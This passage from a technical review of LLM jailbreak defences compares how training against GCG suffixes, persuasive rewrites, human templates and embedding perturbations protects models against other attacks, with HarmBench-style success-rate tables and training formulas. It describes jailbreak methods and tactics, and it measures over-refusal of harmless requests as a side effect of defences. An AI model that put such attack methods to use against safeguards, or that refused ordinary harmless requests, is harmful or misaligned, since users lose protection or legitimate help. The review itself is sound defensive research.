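The suffix's effect is clearest on the 200 standard behaviours. Llama 2 7B Chat refuses every direct request for them, and templates succeed 0.1% of the time. GCG succeeds on 69 of them (34.5%), so the suffix must be responsible for all of those successes. R2D2, by contrast, resists suffixes but not TAP.

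The protection against GCG is weaker still on contextual behaviours. GCG's success rate is 80.0% on Vicuna and 58.0% on Llama 2 7B Chat, a relative reduction of 28%, whereas the success rate of direct requests falls from 52.0% to 3.0%. Llama 2 has learned to refuse these requests too, but GCG overturns the refusals more easily.

PAIR and TAP succeed more often than the templates but less often than GCG. All three automated attacks adapt to the target, so adaptation alone can't explain GCG's lead. GCG might lead partly because it tries far more candidates than PAIR and uses the model's gradients.

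The gap between GCG and PAIR is also less certain than it looks in the table. The two attacks were about equally successful on Llama 2 7B Chat in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, and PAP did far better in Zeng and colleagues' own test than in HarmBench. The failure of old templates is therefore much weaker evidence about readable attacks in general than about the templates themselves.

Over-refusal probably doesn't explain the low rates, because Llama 2 7B Chat complied with nearly all of the harmless requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. However, Meta's results on borderline prompts show that particular words can trigger a refusal.

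### Is Vicuna a fair comparison?

Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat share pretrained weights, but they differ in more than red-team data. Vicuna's developers trained its first version on conversations with closed chatbots such as GPT-4, and presumably used similar material for v1.5. Those conversations may have included refusals that Vicuna learned to imitate. Vicuna 7B complies with only 21.5% of direct requests for standard behaviours, so it is a poor stand-in for a model without safety training.

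Llama 2 Chat went through context distillation and RLHF for both helpfulness and safety. Any of these could have changed how it responds to suffixes, so comparing it with Vicuna can't isolate the effect of training on human-written attacks.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested another descendant of Llama 2, Orca 2 7B, whose fine-tuning did not explicitly address safety. Using it as the baseline gives some idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. The success rate for templates still falls by 98%, from 39.2% to 0.8%, but the rate for GCG falls by only 29%, from 46.0% to 32.5%. GCG run directly on Orca 2 must have missed many suffixes that work, because suffixes transferred from other models succeeded 60.1% of the time. Measured from 60.1%, the reduction is 46%.

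The choice of comparison model affects the estimate for GCG but hardly changes the estimate for templates. In one experiment, Meta compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2 Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The version trained with them earned higher safety scores on Meta's test prompts. Running GCG on both would be a much better test of how far training on human red-team prompts protects against suffixes, because little else differs between the two versions.

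### Weak searches make a model look robust

GCG is one of several programs that search for a suffix. PEZ and GBDA search with continuous stand-ins for tokens and convert the result into real ones. UAT changes each token only once, using an estimate from the gradient. AutoPrompt works much like GCG but picks its candidate tokens differently. Mazeika and colleagues ran all of them on the same models:

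| Search method | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 24.3% | 0.8% |
| GBDA | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| PEZ | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| UAT | 19.3% | 4.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 56.3% | 15.3% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 32.5% |

An evaluation that used only PEZ, GBDA and UAT would have measured a suffix attack success rate below 5% on all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, suggesting that training on human attacks protects almost perfectly against suffixes. GCG found working suffixes that those methods missed.

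The three weak searches are uninformative because they are poor attacks on almost any model. In the Vicuna column, each succeeds less often than the plain request with no suffix. Their low success on Llama 2 Chat mostly reflects how rarely that model complies with direct requests.

Likewise, GCG's 32.5% is a lower bound on how often a suffix of that length could work. R2D2's low GCG figures are also lower bounds, but transferred suffixes failed against R2D2 too, which is some independent evidence that it resists suffix attacks.

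### Suffixes found on other models

Mazeika and colleagues optimized the transferred suffixes jointly on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B. The suffixes succeeded 19.7% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 16.4% on the 13B model, but these rates don't measure transfer from other models, because both models were used in the optimization. The 70B version was not, so its 22.1% rate does measure transfer, though two of the source models were smaller Llama 2 versions with the same safety training.

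Mazeika and colleagues note that OpenAI's chatbots underwent extensive red teaming and safety training. None of them was in the group of models used to optimize the suffixes. On standard behaviours, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7.0% of direct requests, 1.5% of requests using human-written templates and 21.0% of requests with a transferred suffix. On GPT-3.5 Turbo of the same month, transferred suffixes raised compliance from 35.0% to 55.8%, while templates lowered it.

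This resembles the Llama 2 result, but PAIR and TAP succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo about twice as often as the transferred suffixes, at 39.0% and 41.7%. The suffixes were at a disadvantage because GCG could not search on GPT-4 Turbo directly. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which could have included suffixes by November.

### A controlled experiment that taught very little refusal

Comparisons between finished models leave many differences uncontrolled. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports a better-controlled experiment, in which Jain and colleagues trained one model with human red-team prompts and another without them.

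Jain and colleagues mixed human red-team prompts into Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions. The prompts came from a large dataset that Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, in which people had tried to get harmful replies from a language model. A fifth of the examples sampled during training were red-team prompts, each paired with a refusal that began "I am sorry, as an AI model". Jain and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, Meta's first-generation base model, on this mixture for three passes through the data. They also took Alpaca 7B, the same model after ordinary instruction training, and trained it on the mixture for another 500 steps.

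The researchers used GCG to find a 20-token attack suffix on two other models, Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B. They report no new search against the models they had trained.

| Starting model | Red-team prompts in training | Direct request | With GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca 7B | 20%, for 500 steps | 89% | 95% |

GCG succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended model, and 96% and 95% of the time against the trained models. This is weak evidence that protection against human attacks doesn't carry over to suffixes, because the training hardly taught the models to refuse even plain requests. The undefended model also complied with 95% of direct requests, so a suffix could add almost nothing to its compliance rate.

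The last row contains the only hint about transfer. Its model was trained from Alpaca, the model in the first row, which refused 5% of direct requests and 4% of those with the suffix. Further training raised these figures to 11% and 5%, a gain of six points without the suffix but only one with it, even though the search had never used the resulting model. This fits the Llama 2 results, but differences of a few points are weak evidence.

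Faulty measurement probably doesn't explain the missing refusals. Jain and colleagues judged success by looking for stock phrases, which is usually a weakness. But their list included "I am sorry", so the method would have caught the refusal they trained the models to give, which the models seldom produced.

Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher procedure that additionally trained the model away from the harmful reply recorded in the dataset. With a 20% share of red-team prompts, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With shares of 10% and 5%, it repeated one token for almost every prompt, so they gave no attack results.

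R2D2's away loss has a similar purpose but didn't cause this collapse, possibly because it has a lower limit. If $p$ is the probability of the harmful text, R2D2's loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which can't fall below zero. Gradient ascent on the harmful text amounts to minimizing $\log p$, which has no lower limit, so training can always lower it further by making the text less likely, even if the rest of the model's output gets worse.

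Results for Koala, another model tested in HarmBench, also suggest that adding red-team prompts to ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough to make a model resistant. Koala's developers fine-tuned it from first-generation LLaMA on data that included adversarial prompts from an Anthropic dataset. Mazeika and colleagues found that Koala 7B still complied with 49.5% of direct requests for standard behaviours, and that GCG succeeded on 82.5%. Llama 2 Chat's resistance must depend a good deal on how Meta used its red-team prompts, or on how many it had.

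### Training on tactics from real users

Red-team data may also fail because its attacks are too simple. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counted the distinct jailbreak tactics in prompts from several collections. Prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, contained 1.8 tactics on average, compared with 6.3 in jailbreaks that ordinary users had sent to chatbots.

The researchers built their training set, WildJailbreak, from those users' attempts. They took conversations from two public chat logs and kept 16,850 prompts that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to search for more, and it found about 5,700 distinct ones. For instance, some users put a content warning before the forbidden material or presented it as a joke. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B then wrote the WildJailbreak prompts by applying two to seven of these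 human tactics, chosen at random, to each plain harmful request.

WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples are plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each of these. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the Llama 2 7B base model on the same general instructions, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Because these models share their starting weights and general instructions, they allow a comparison that Vicuna doesn't. The first column below covers HarmBench's standard behaviours. The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) templates are human-written.

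| Safety data added | Direct requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak attacks | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

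Training a model to refuse plain requests gives it limited protection against disguised ones. The second model refuses nearly all direct requests, reducing their success rate by 97%, but it reduces the success rate of DAN templates by only 34%. Adding disguised requests to the training data raises that reduction to 79%. The full mixture hardly changes over-refusal on XSTest, which goes from 8.4% of harmless prompts to 8.8%. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the improvement on templates, because several smaller mixtures of all four kinds of data also kept their success rate to 25% or less.

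Surprisingly, adding harmless examples to the training on disguised requests cut the success rate of DAN templates from 44.3% to 16.0%. The model trained without those examples also refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests. Perhaps it had learned to refuse anything in WildJailbreak's style, which is no help against a template in a different style. Once the training included harmless requests in the same disguise, the model had to base its refusals on what the user was asking for. R2D2's training included no harmless requests with suffixes, and its refusals on contextual behaviours suggest that it learned a similar shortcut.

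Other datasets gave narrower protection, even among readable attacks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on DAN prompts cut the success rate of DAN templates from 66.0% to 27.3%, but that of WildJailbreak's attacks only from 71.0% to 68.3%. Training on HH-RLHF lowered compliance with direct requests from 59.1% to 45.3%, but the success rate of DAN templates rose slightly, from 66.0% to 68.0%. If protection transfers this poorly between kinds of readable attack, there is little reason to assume it extends to suffixes.

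The WildTeaming researchers evaluated their trained models on direct requests, templates and WildJailbreak's own attacks, but not on suffixes, whether transferred from other models or optimized against the new weights. They used GCG, a suffix search method, only as a comparison attack on other models. Successful GCG prompts against Vicuna 7B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of about 4,063, compared with 8.65 for WildTeaming's, which shows how different such suffixes would be from the prompts in WildJailbreak.

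Others can still run the missing test because the researchers released their models and code. They estimate that GCG takes 15 hours on one A100 to produce 30 attacks for a single request. At that rate, producing one suffix for each of the 159 standard behaviours in their test set would take about 80 hours.

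## Suffix training and persuasion training tested side by side

R2D2 and Llama 2 Chat differ in their base models, training methods and data, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of training on each kind of attack. A fairer test would run the same attacks on a suffix-trained and a persuasion-trained version of one model. Dékány and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) came close to this when they re-tested R2D2 alongside PAP-AT, a version of Zephyr 7B that they trained on persuasive rewrites and no suffixes. PAP-AT was only a baseline for their method, MixAT, but its results are the most direct evidence on whether persuasion training protects against suffixes.

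### How PAP-AT gets its training prompts

The harmful part of the training data has 100 requests, with 1,188 harmful replies between them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and pick one of PAP's 40 persuasion techniques at random.
2. Have a language model rewrite the request with that technique. In one rewrite that Dékány and colleagues print, a request for help attacking a database becomes a question about how an ethical hacker might test it for weaknesses.
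3. Train the model to answer the rewrite with "Sorry, I can't do that", and make the recorded harmful reply less probable.
4. Mix in about seven ordinary conversations from UltraChat for every harmful example.

Training lasted 300 updates of 64 examples each, and about 2,400 of the examples contained persuasive prompts. It changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The run took under three hours on two A100s, and the rewrites cost less than a dollar.

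Two features of this procedure affect the results. Unlike R2D2's suffixes, the rewrites don't adapt to the model during training. PAP-AT also never trains on a harmful request in its original wording.

### The two models under the same attacks

The table gives success rates on 40 HarmBench behaviours, none of them about copyright. The brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals, calculated from the counts. These account for the small number of behaviours but not for other sources of error.

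| Attack | Undefended Zephyr 7B | R2D2 (suffixes) | PAP-AT (persuasion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0% (71–93) | 7.5% (3–20) | 17.5% (9–32) |
| GCG | 85.0% (71–93) | 0.0% (0–9) | 55.0% (40–69) |
| PAP | 87.5% (74–95) | 65.0% (50–78) | 2.5% (0–13) |
| TAP | 85.0% (71–93) | 15.0% (7–29) | 5.0% (1–17) |
| PAIR | 97.5% (87–100) | 7.5% (3–20) | 15.0% (7–29) |
| AutoDAN | 90.0% (77–96) | 7.5% (3–20) | 2.5% (0–13) |
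| Human-written templates | 100.0% (91–100) | 45.0% (31–60) | 57.5% (42–71) |
| At least one attack | 100.0% (91–100) | 77.5% (62–88) | 77.5% (62–88) |

(The bar chart at the start of the paper has different values for some of these. It puts GCG at 92.5% on undefended Zephyr, 2.5% on R2D2 and 47.5% on PAP-AT, and PAP-AT's compliance with direct requests at 25.0%. The figures here come from the main results table, and both sets point the same way.)

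Each model does best against the attack family it trained on. GCG never succeeds against R2D2 but succeeds against PAP-AT on more than half of the behaviours, and PAP shows the opposite pattern. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. For PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and the templates, the two models' intervals overlap, so 40 behaviours are too few to show which model is stronger.

Persuasion training lowered GCG's success rate by 35%, but it lowered compliance with direct requests more, by 79%. Adding a suffix raises the attacker's success rate on the trained model from 17.5% to 55.0%, whereas it did not raise it on undefended Zephyr. Llama 2 Chat showed the same pattern.

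PAP-AT's protection carried over much better to PAIR and TAP, which were also absent from its training but reword requests as PAP does. Over-refusal doesn't explain this, because PAP-AT complied with 94.0% of XSTest's harmless requests and 97.5% of Harmless, a set of 40 simple questions phrased like HarmBench's requests. R2D2 complied with 33.6% and 30.0% on the same two sets.

The templates still break 57.5% of behaviours on PAP-AT, surprisingly, given that they are readable and often resemble persuasion. The cause may be that PAP-AT was trained only on reworded requests, while templates and GCG both leave the harmful request in its original words. PAP-AT even complies with direct requests more often than with PAP's versions of them. AutoDAN doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also starts from templates but succeeds only 2.5% of the time.

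### Counting attempts

Part of the difference between AutoDAN and the templates may come from the number of attempts each is allowed. HarmBench averages the template score over prompts, but Dékány and colleagues seem to have counted a behaviour as broken if any template worked. Every template and PAP score in their main table is a multiple of 1/40, which would be rare for an average over several prompts per behaviour.

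This would also explain why R2D2 does worse against templates here (45.0%) than on HarmBench's standard behaviours (5.2%). If each template had a 5.2% chance of success and the chances were independent, twelve templates would be enough to break 45% of behaviours. The test also uses ten PAP rewrites per behaviour, one for each of ten techniques. A 10% success rate per rewrite would give $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$, which is R2D2's score. Real attempts aren't independent, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, but the counting rule can still turn a low rate per prompt into a high rate per behaviour.

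The last row of the table takes the same idea further. Dékány and colleagues call it the At Least One Attack Success Rate (ALO-ASR). If $B$ is the set of behaviours, $G$ the set of attacks, and $s(y,g)$ is 1 when attack $g$ breaks behaviour $y$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{ALO-ASR} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{y \in B} \max_{g \in G} s(y,g).$$

By this measure, R2D2 and PAP-AT are equally weak, since attacks succeeded on 31 of 40 behaviours against each. PAP accounts for 26 of the 31 on R2D2. On PAP-AT, the templates account for 23 and other attacks, probably mostly GCG, account for the remaining 8.

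Adding an attack can only raise this measure, so scores are comparable only between models that faced the same attacks. The judge's mistakes also accumulate, because one false positive among all the replies for a behaviour marks that behaviour as broken. The measure also hides that the two models have the same score for different reasons, which is the important point for transfer.

### Why R2D2's PAIR and TAP results conflict with HarmBench

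Mazeika and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 57.5% of standard behaviours and 67.0% of contextual ones, and TAP on 76.5% and 78.0%. Whatever mix of the two types the 40 behaviours in the new test contain, one would expect success rates of about 60% for PAIR and 77% for TAP. The actual rates were 7.5% and 15.0%. If these new figures are right, suffix training transfers very well to readable attacks that adapt to the model, contrary to what the HarmBench results suggest.

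The gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. The attacker model can't explain it either, because both studies used Mixtral 8x7B to write the prompts. The new test used GPT-4o as the judge that guides PAIR and TAP, while HarmBench used Mixtral, and a stronger judge should, if anything, help the attacks.

The searches were short. PAIR ran 20 conversations of three rounds each, and TAP could write at most 28 drafts. But these settings are enough to get past ordinary refusals. On an undefended Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model from Alibaba that complied with only 10.0% of direct requests, PAIR succeeded on 97.5% of behaviours and TAP on 87.5%.

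A more promising explanation is the chat template, the set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It is unrelated to jailbreak templates. R2D2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falls from 56.1% to 47.8% when the questions are in Zephyr's chat format, while undefended Zephyr loses less than a point. Dékány and colleagues used chat templates in their attack tests. If the format makes R2D2 more likely to refuse, that could explain both its refusals of harmless requests and its low PAIR and TAP figures. HarmBench has no over-refusal test, so it's impossible to tell whether R2D2 refused harmless requests as often in that setting.

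However, the same study contains a result that neither the format nor over-refusal can easily explain. Dékány and colleagues also attacked the Zephyr models on 40 requests from the harmful half of XSTest:

| Attack on R2D2 | 40 HarmBench behaviours | 40 harmful XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| PAP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| TAP | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 87.5% |

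On the XSTest requests, PAIR works almost as well on R2D2 as on undefended Zephyr (90.0%). R2D2 refuses all of these requests when asked directly, so the attack must be responsible for its compliance. This R2D2 appears to be the one from HarmBench, and the result comes from the same group's test of the same model.

Two further results suggest that the low figures understate R2D2's weakness. TAP prompts written for undefended Zephyr succeeded on R2D2 25.0% of the time, more often than TAP prompts written for R2D2 itself. PAIR prompts written for another defended version of Zephyr succeeded on R2D2 20.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for PAIR prompts written for R2D2. These are differences of four or five behaviours, but the searches against R2D2 probably missed prompts that would have worked.

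PAIR's results also vary greatly between runs on partly robust models. When Dékány and colleagues ran the attack three times on the other defended Zephyr model, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. They did not report repeated runs for R2D2.

The most likely explanation is some combination of an unlucky run and a model that, in chat format, refuses nearly anything resembling HarmBench's more explicit requests. Running PAIR on R2D2 several times, with and without the chat template, would largely settle the question. Until someone does that, HarmBench's larger samples deserve more weight, and the 7.5% and 15.0% figures are poor evidence that suffix training protects against PAIR and TAP.

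### Persuasion training on other models

Dékány and colleagues applied the PAP-AT recipe to five more models. The table gives the success rates before and after training.

| Model | Direct request | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0 → 17.5% | 87.5 → 2.5% | 97.5 → 15.0% | 85.0 → 55.0% | 100.0 → 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.0 → 12.5% | 77.5 → 10.0% | 95.0 → 65.0% | 80.0 → 50.0% | 100.0 → 100.0% |
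| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 → 22.5% | 45.0 → 2.5% | 67.5 → 22.5% | 47.5 → 52.5% | 82.5 → 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 → 15.0% | 67.5 → 5.0% | 77.5 → 22.5% | 57.5 → 55.0% | 100.0 → 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.0 → 5.0% | 57.5 → 10.0% | 82.5 → 50.0% | 70.0 → 67.5% | 100.0 → 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.0 → 17.5% | 60.0 → 35.0% | 97.5 → 92.5% | 70.0 → 80.0% | 100.0 → 100.0% |

After persuasion training, GCG's success rate fell by 30 points on Zephyr and Mistral, the two models that had complied with most direct requests before training. The other four models already refused at least 70% of direct requests, and on them GCG succeeded for 98 of 160 behaviours before training and 102 after. Persuasion training seems to help against suffixes only where it teaches a model to refuse direct requests. A model that already refuses them gains no protection against suffixes, even when PAP's success rate falls from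 45.0% to 2.5%, as it did on Llama 3 8B.

The effect of persuasion training on template attacks varies widely between models. It nearly eliminates successful attacks on Qwen2.5 14B but has no effect on Mistral 7B, where the templates still break every behaviour. A developer who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that persuasion training secures a model against templates or that it doesn't.

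On Qwen2.5 32B, the training largely failed. PAP still succeeded on 35.0% of behaviours, GCG's success rate rose slightly, and AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55.0%. MixAT reduced PAP's success rate to zero on the same model with the same number of updates, so the model's size isn't an obstacle in itself. These results therefore provide little evidence about transfer, because the training produced little protection that could transfer.

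### Combining persuasion with perturbations

MixAT adds a second kind of attack to the persuasive rewrites. A continuous attack leaves the text alone and nudges its embeddings in whatever direction makes the harmful reply more probable. MixAT applies the nudge to a rewritten request, so in the notation used for adversarial training, its set of allowed attacks is

$$N_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

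Here $x'$ is a persuasive rewrite of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is the nudge, with length at most $\epsilon = 0.075$. By default, half of the harmful batches use perturbed rewrites and the other half use perturbed plain requests.

MixAT perturbs rewritten prompts because rewriting moves a prompt far from the original request, and the perturbation then explores the area around the rewrite. A simpler variant, DualAT, uses unperturbed rewrites in some batches and perturbed plain requests in others, so its adversarial set is the union $R(x) \cup B_2(x,\epsilon)$. Another variant, MixAT + GCG, replaces a tenth of the harmful training data with GCG suffixes, which are also perturbed.

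| Zephyr 7B | PAP-AT | DualAT | MixAT | MixAT + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| PAP | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GCG | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written templates | 57.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| At least one attack | 77.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 47.2% | 74.0% | 56.4% |

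Both combinations remove most of PAP-AT's weakness to GCG without training on any suffixes. Since the persuasive rewrites alone left GCG's success rate at 55.0%, the perturbed examples must account for most of the improvement.

The DualAT results also give some support to the idea that PAP-AT is weak against templates because it wasn't trained on plain requests. When only a tenth of the harmful batches contained perturbed plain requests, templates and direct requests each succeeded 2.5% of the time, but GCG still succeeded 30.0% of the time. The perturbations may also have helped, and Dékány and colleagues didn't test adding plain requests without them.

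Stacking the two kinds of attack in training (MixAT) usually works better than alternating between them (DualAT). MixAT had a lower ALO-ASR at eight of the nine mixing proportions tested between 10% and 90%, and the gap was more than 20 points at six of them.

MixAT is not fully robust, despite its zeros. On all 240 non-copyright behaviours in HarmBench's test set, TAP succeeded 1.7% of the time and PAIR 4.5%, and at least one of the attacks tried succeeded on 6.7% of behaviours. That test left out the templates. It also left out GCG, which would have taken six days per model on an A100.

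Over-refusal is a more serious worry. The MixAT version of Llama 3 8B answers only 40.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 98.0% before training, and the two Qwen models answer about as few. Zephyr answers 74.0%, but its score varies with the random seed, with three training runs scoring 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Some of MixAT's robustness must come from refusing anything that sounds alarming, although the models still answer at least 85% of the Harmless questions.

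### Swapping persuasion for suffixes in the same recipe

R2D2 and PAP-AT differ in more than their attacks, including the model that each started from. An experiment in the paper's appendix removes most of these differences. Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT again with GCG suffixes in place of the persuasive rewrites, keeping the perturbations:

| Model and written attacks in training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates |
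|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, persuasion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, suffixes | 37.5% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, persuasion | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, suffixes | 35.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Training on suffixes helped both models resist suffixes but left them open to rewording. On Zephyr, training on perturbed plain requests, with no written attacks, gave similar results for PAP, TAP and PAIR (40.0%, 42.5% and 42.5%), so the suffixes contributed little or nothing against those three attacks. Templates hardly worked on any of the four models. HarmBench found the same pattern in R2D2, which is another reason to distrust the low PAIR and TAP figures in the re-test.

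To save time, Dékány and colleagues generated their suffixes before training, so the suffixes didn't adapt to the model as it changed. Generating them during training might have given broader protection, but R2D2 was trained that way and PAP still succeeded against it on 65.0% of behaviours.

Dékány and colleagues blame the lower diversity of GCG's prompts. That's plausible, because 40 persuasion techniques produce more varied text than one search procedure. But the persuasion-trained models do worse against GCG than the suffix-trained ones, so varied examples of one attack type don't fully replace examples of the other.

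### What it costs to include both

Adding suffixes to the persuasive rewrites gives most of the benefit of each kind of training. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr, from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 5.0% to 2.5% on Qwen2.5 14B. The drop on Zephyr alone, from five broken behaviours to one, could easily be luck, but the combined drop across the three models, from 16 to 3 out of 120, probably isn't. The rates for PAP, TAP and PAIR stayed at 7.5% or below.

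Adding suffixes to MixAT makes training much slower. On one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, training Zephyr took 2 hours 5 minutes with MixAT alone and 16 hours with suffixes added. The paper mentions both a fivefold and an eightfold increase, and these times are closer to eightfold. Training slowed this much even though only a tenth of the harmful examples had suffixes, and GCG ran for 100 steps on each instead of the 500 used in the test attacks.

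A developer could also generate the suffixes once and reuse them. Dékány and colleagues needed 36.6 hours on one H200 to generate them for Zephyr's whole training set, so this saves no time on a single run. Models trained with stored suffixes were about as resistant to GCG as those trained with newly generated ones, with attack success rates of 5.0% on Zephyr and 2.5% on Llama 3 8B. Jain and colleagues had little success training on a fixed set of human-written attacks, but MixAT perturbs its stored suffixes anew against the current model, which may keep them useful as the weights change.

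## Training on continuous perturbations instead of written attacks

MixAT's perturbations come from an earlier method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues slightly shifted the embeddings of harmful requests and trained models to refuse the altered requests. CAT is a good test of transfer because its training contains neither suffixes nor readable jailbreaks. If it protected equally well against both, a single internal defence might cover both kinds of attack.

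### Why shift embeddings?

Shifting embeddings takes far less compute than a GCG search because the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing candidate tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each attack update in R2D2, compared with 10 of each for CAT's entire attack.

Over a full training run, they count 166 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 700. The practical saving in compute is smaller. Their R2D2 count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 harmful prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with 8. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr 7B takes about 13 GPU-hours with CAT, compared with 128 for R2D2.

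### The inner and outer steps

Let a harmful request $x$ have $n$ tokens. The attacker may add a shift $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, within the set

$$T(x) = \{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The bound $\epsilon$ is expressed as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It is 0.075 for Zephyr, so each token's embedding can move by at most 7.5% of that average.

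The inner step looks for the most damaging shift. It repeats the following update 10 times, where $\hat{y}$ is the harmful reply, $\alpha$ is the step size and $f_\theta$ gives the model's probability for a reply:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^t)\right)$$

The outer step then changes the model's weights. With the shift held fixed, CAT minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

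$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The terms play the same roles as R2D2's toward, away and fine-tuning losses. Here $y$ is the fixed refusal and $y_u$ is a good reply to an ordinary prompt $x_u$, again from UltraChat. The middle term, the away loss, has no lower limit, like the loss used in the training that made Jain and colleagues' models repeat one token. CAT therefore sets a cut-off below which lowering this term further barely reduces the total loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's bounded away loss, but found no setting that left the model both robust and useful.

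Their second method, CAPO, uses the same inner step but no ordinary conversations. (Earlier versions of the paper call CAT "C-AdvUL" and CAPO "C-AdvIPO".) It compares the model with its original weights $\theta_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

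With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is smallest at $h = 2$. At this target, the probability of refusal divided by that of the harmful reply is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high for the model under attack as for the original model without an attack. The loss rises equally on either side of the target, so CAPO does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

The shifted embeddings almost never correspond to text, because tokens occupy only tens of thousands of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a small shift lands between those points. The perturbations also keep the number of tokens fixed, so they cannot add a suffix or expand the request into a persuasive paragraph. Any protection against those attacks therefore has to transfer from training on a different kind of perturbation.

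### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 HarmBench behaviours. The table gives success rates before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70.0 → 5.0% | 12.5 → 5.0% | 27.5 → 15.0% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70.0 → 17.5% | 12.5 → 5.0% | 27.5 → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25.0 → 5.0% | 12.5 → 2.5% | 40.0 → 40.0% |
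| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25.0 → 0.0% | 12.5 → 0.0% | 40.0 → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5% | 65.0 → 0.0% | 90.0 → 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 87.5 → 20.0% | 65.0 → 0.0% | 90.0 → 7.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75.0 → 5.0% | 60.0 → 0.0% | 87.5 → 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CAT | 42.5 → 5.0% | 10.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% |

(The figures for CAPO on Mistral come from a bar chart in the conference version of the paper. The chart and the results table disagree on several other values. The table also labels the Zephyr row CAPO, but its other scores match the chart's CAT model.)

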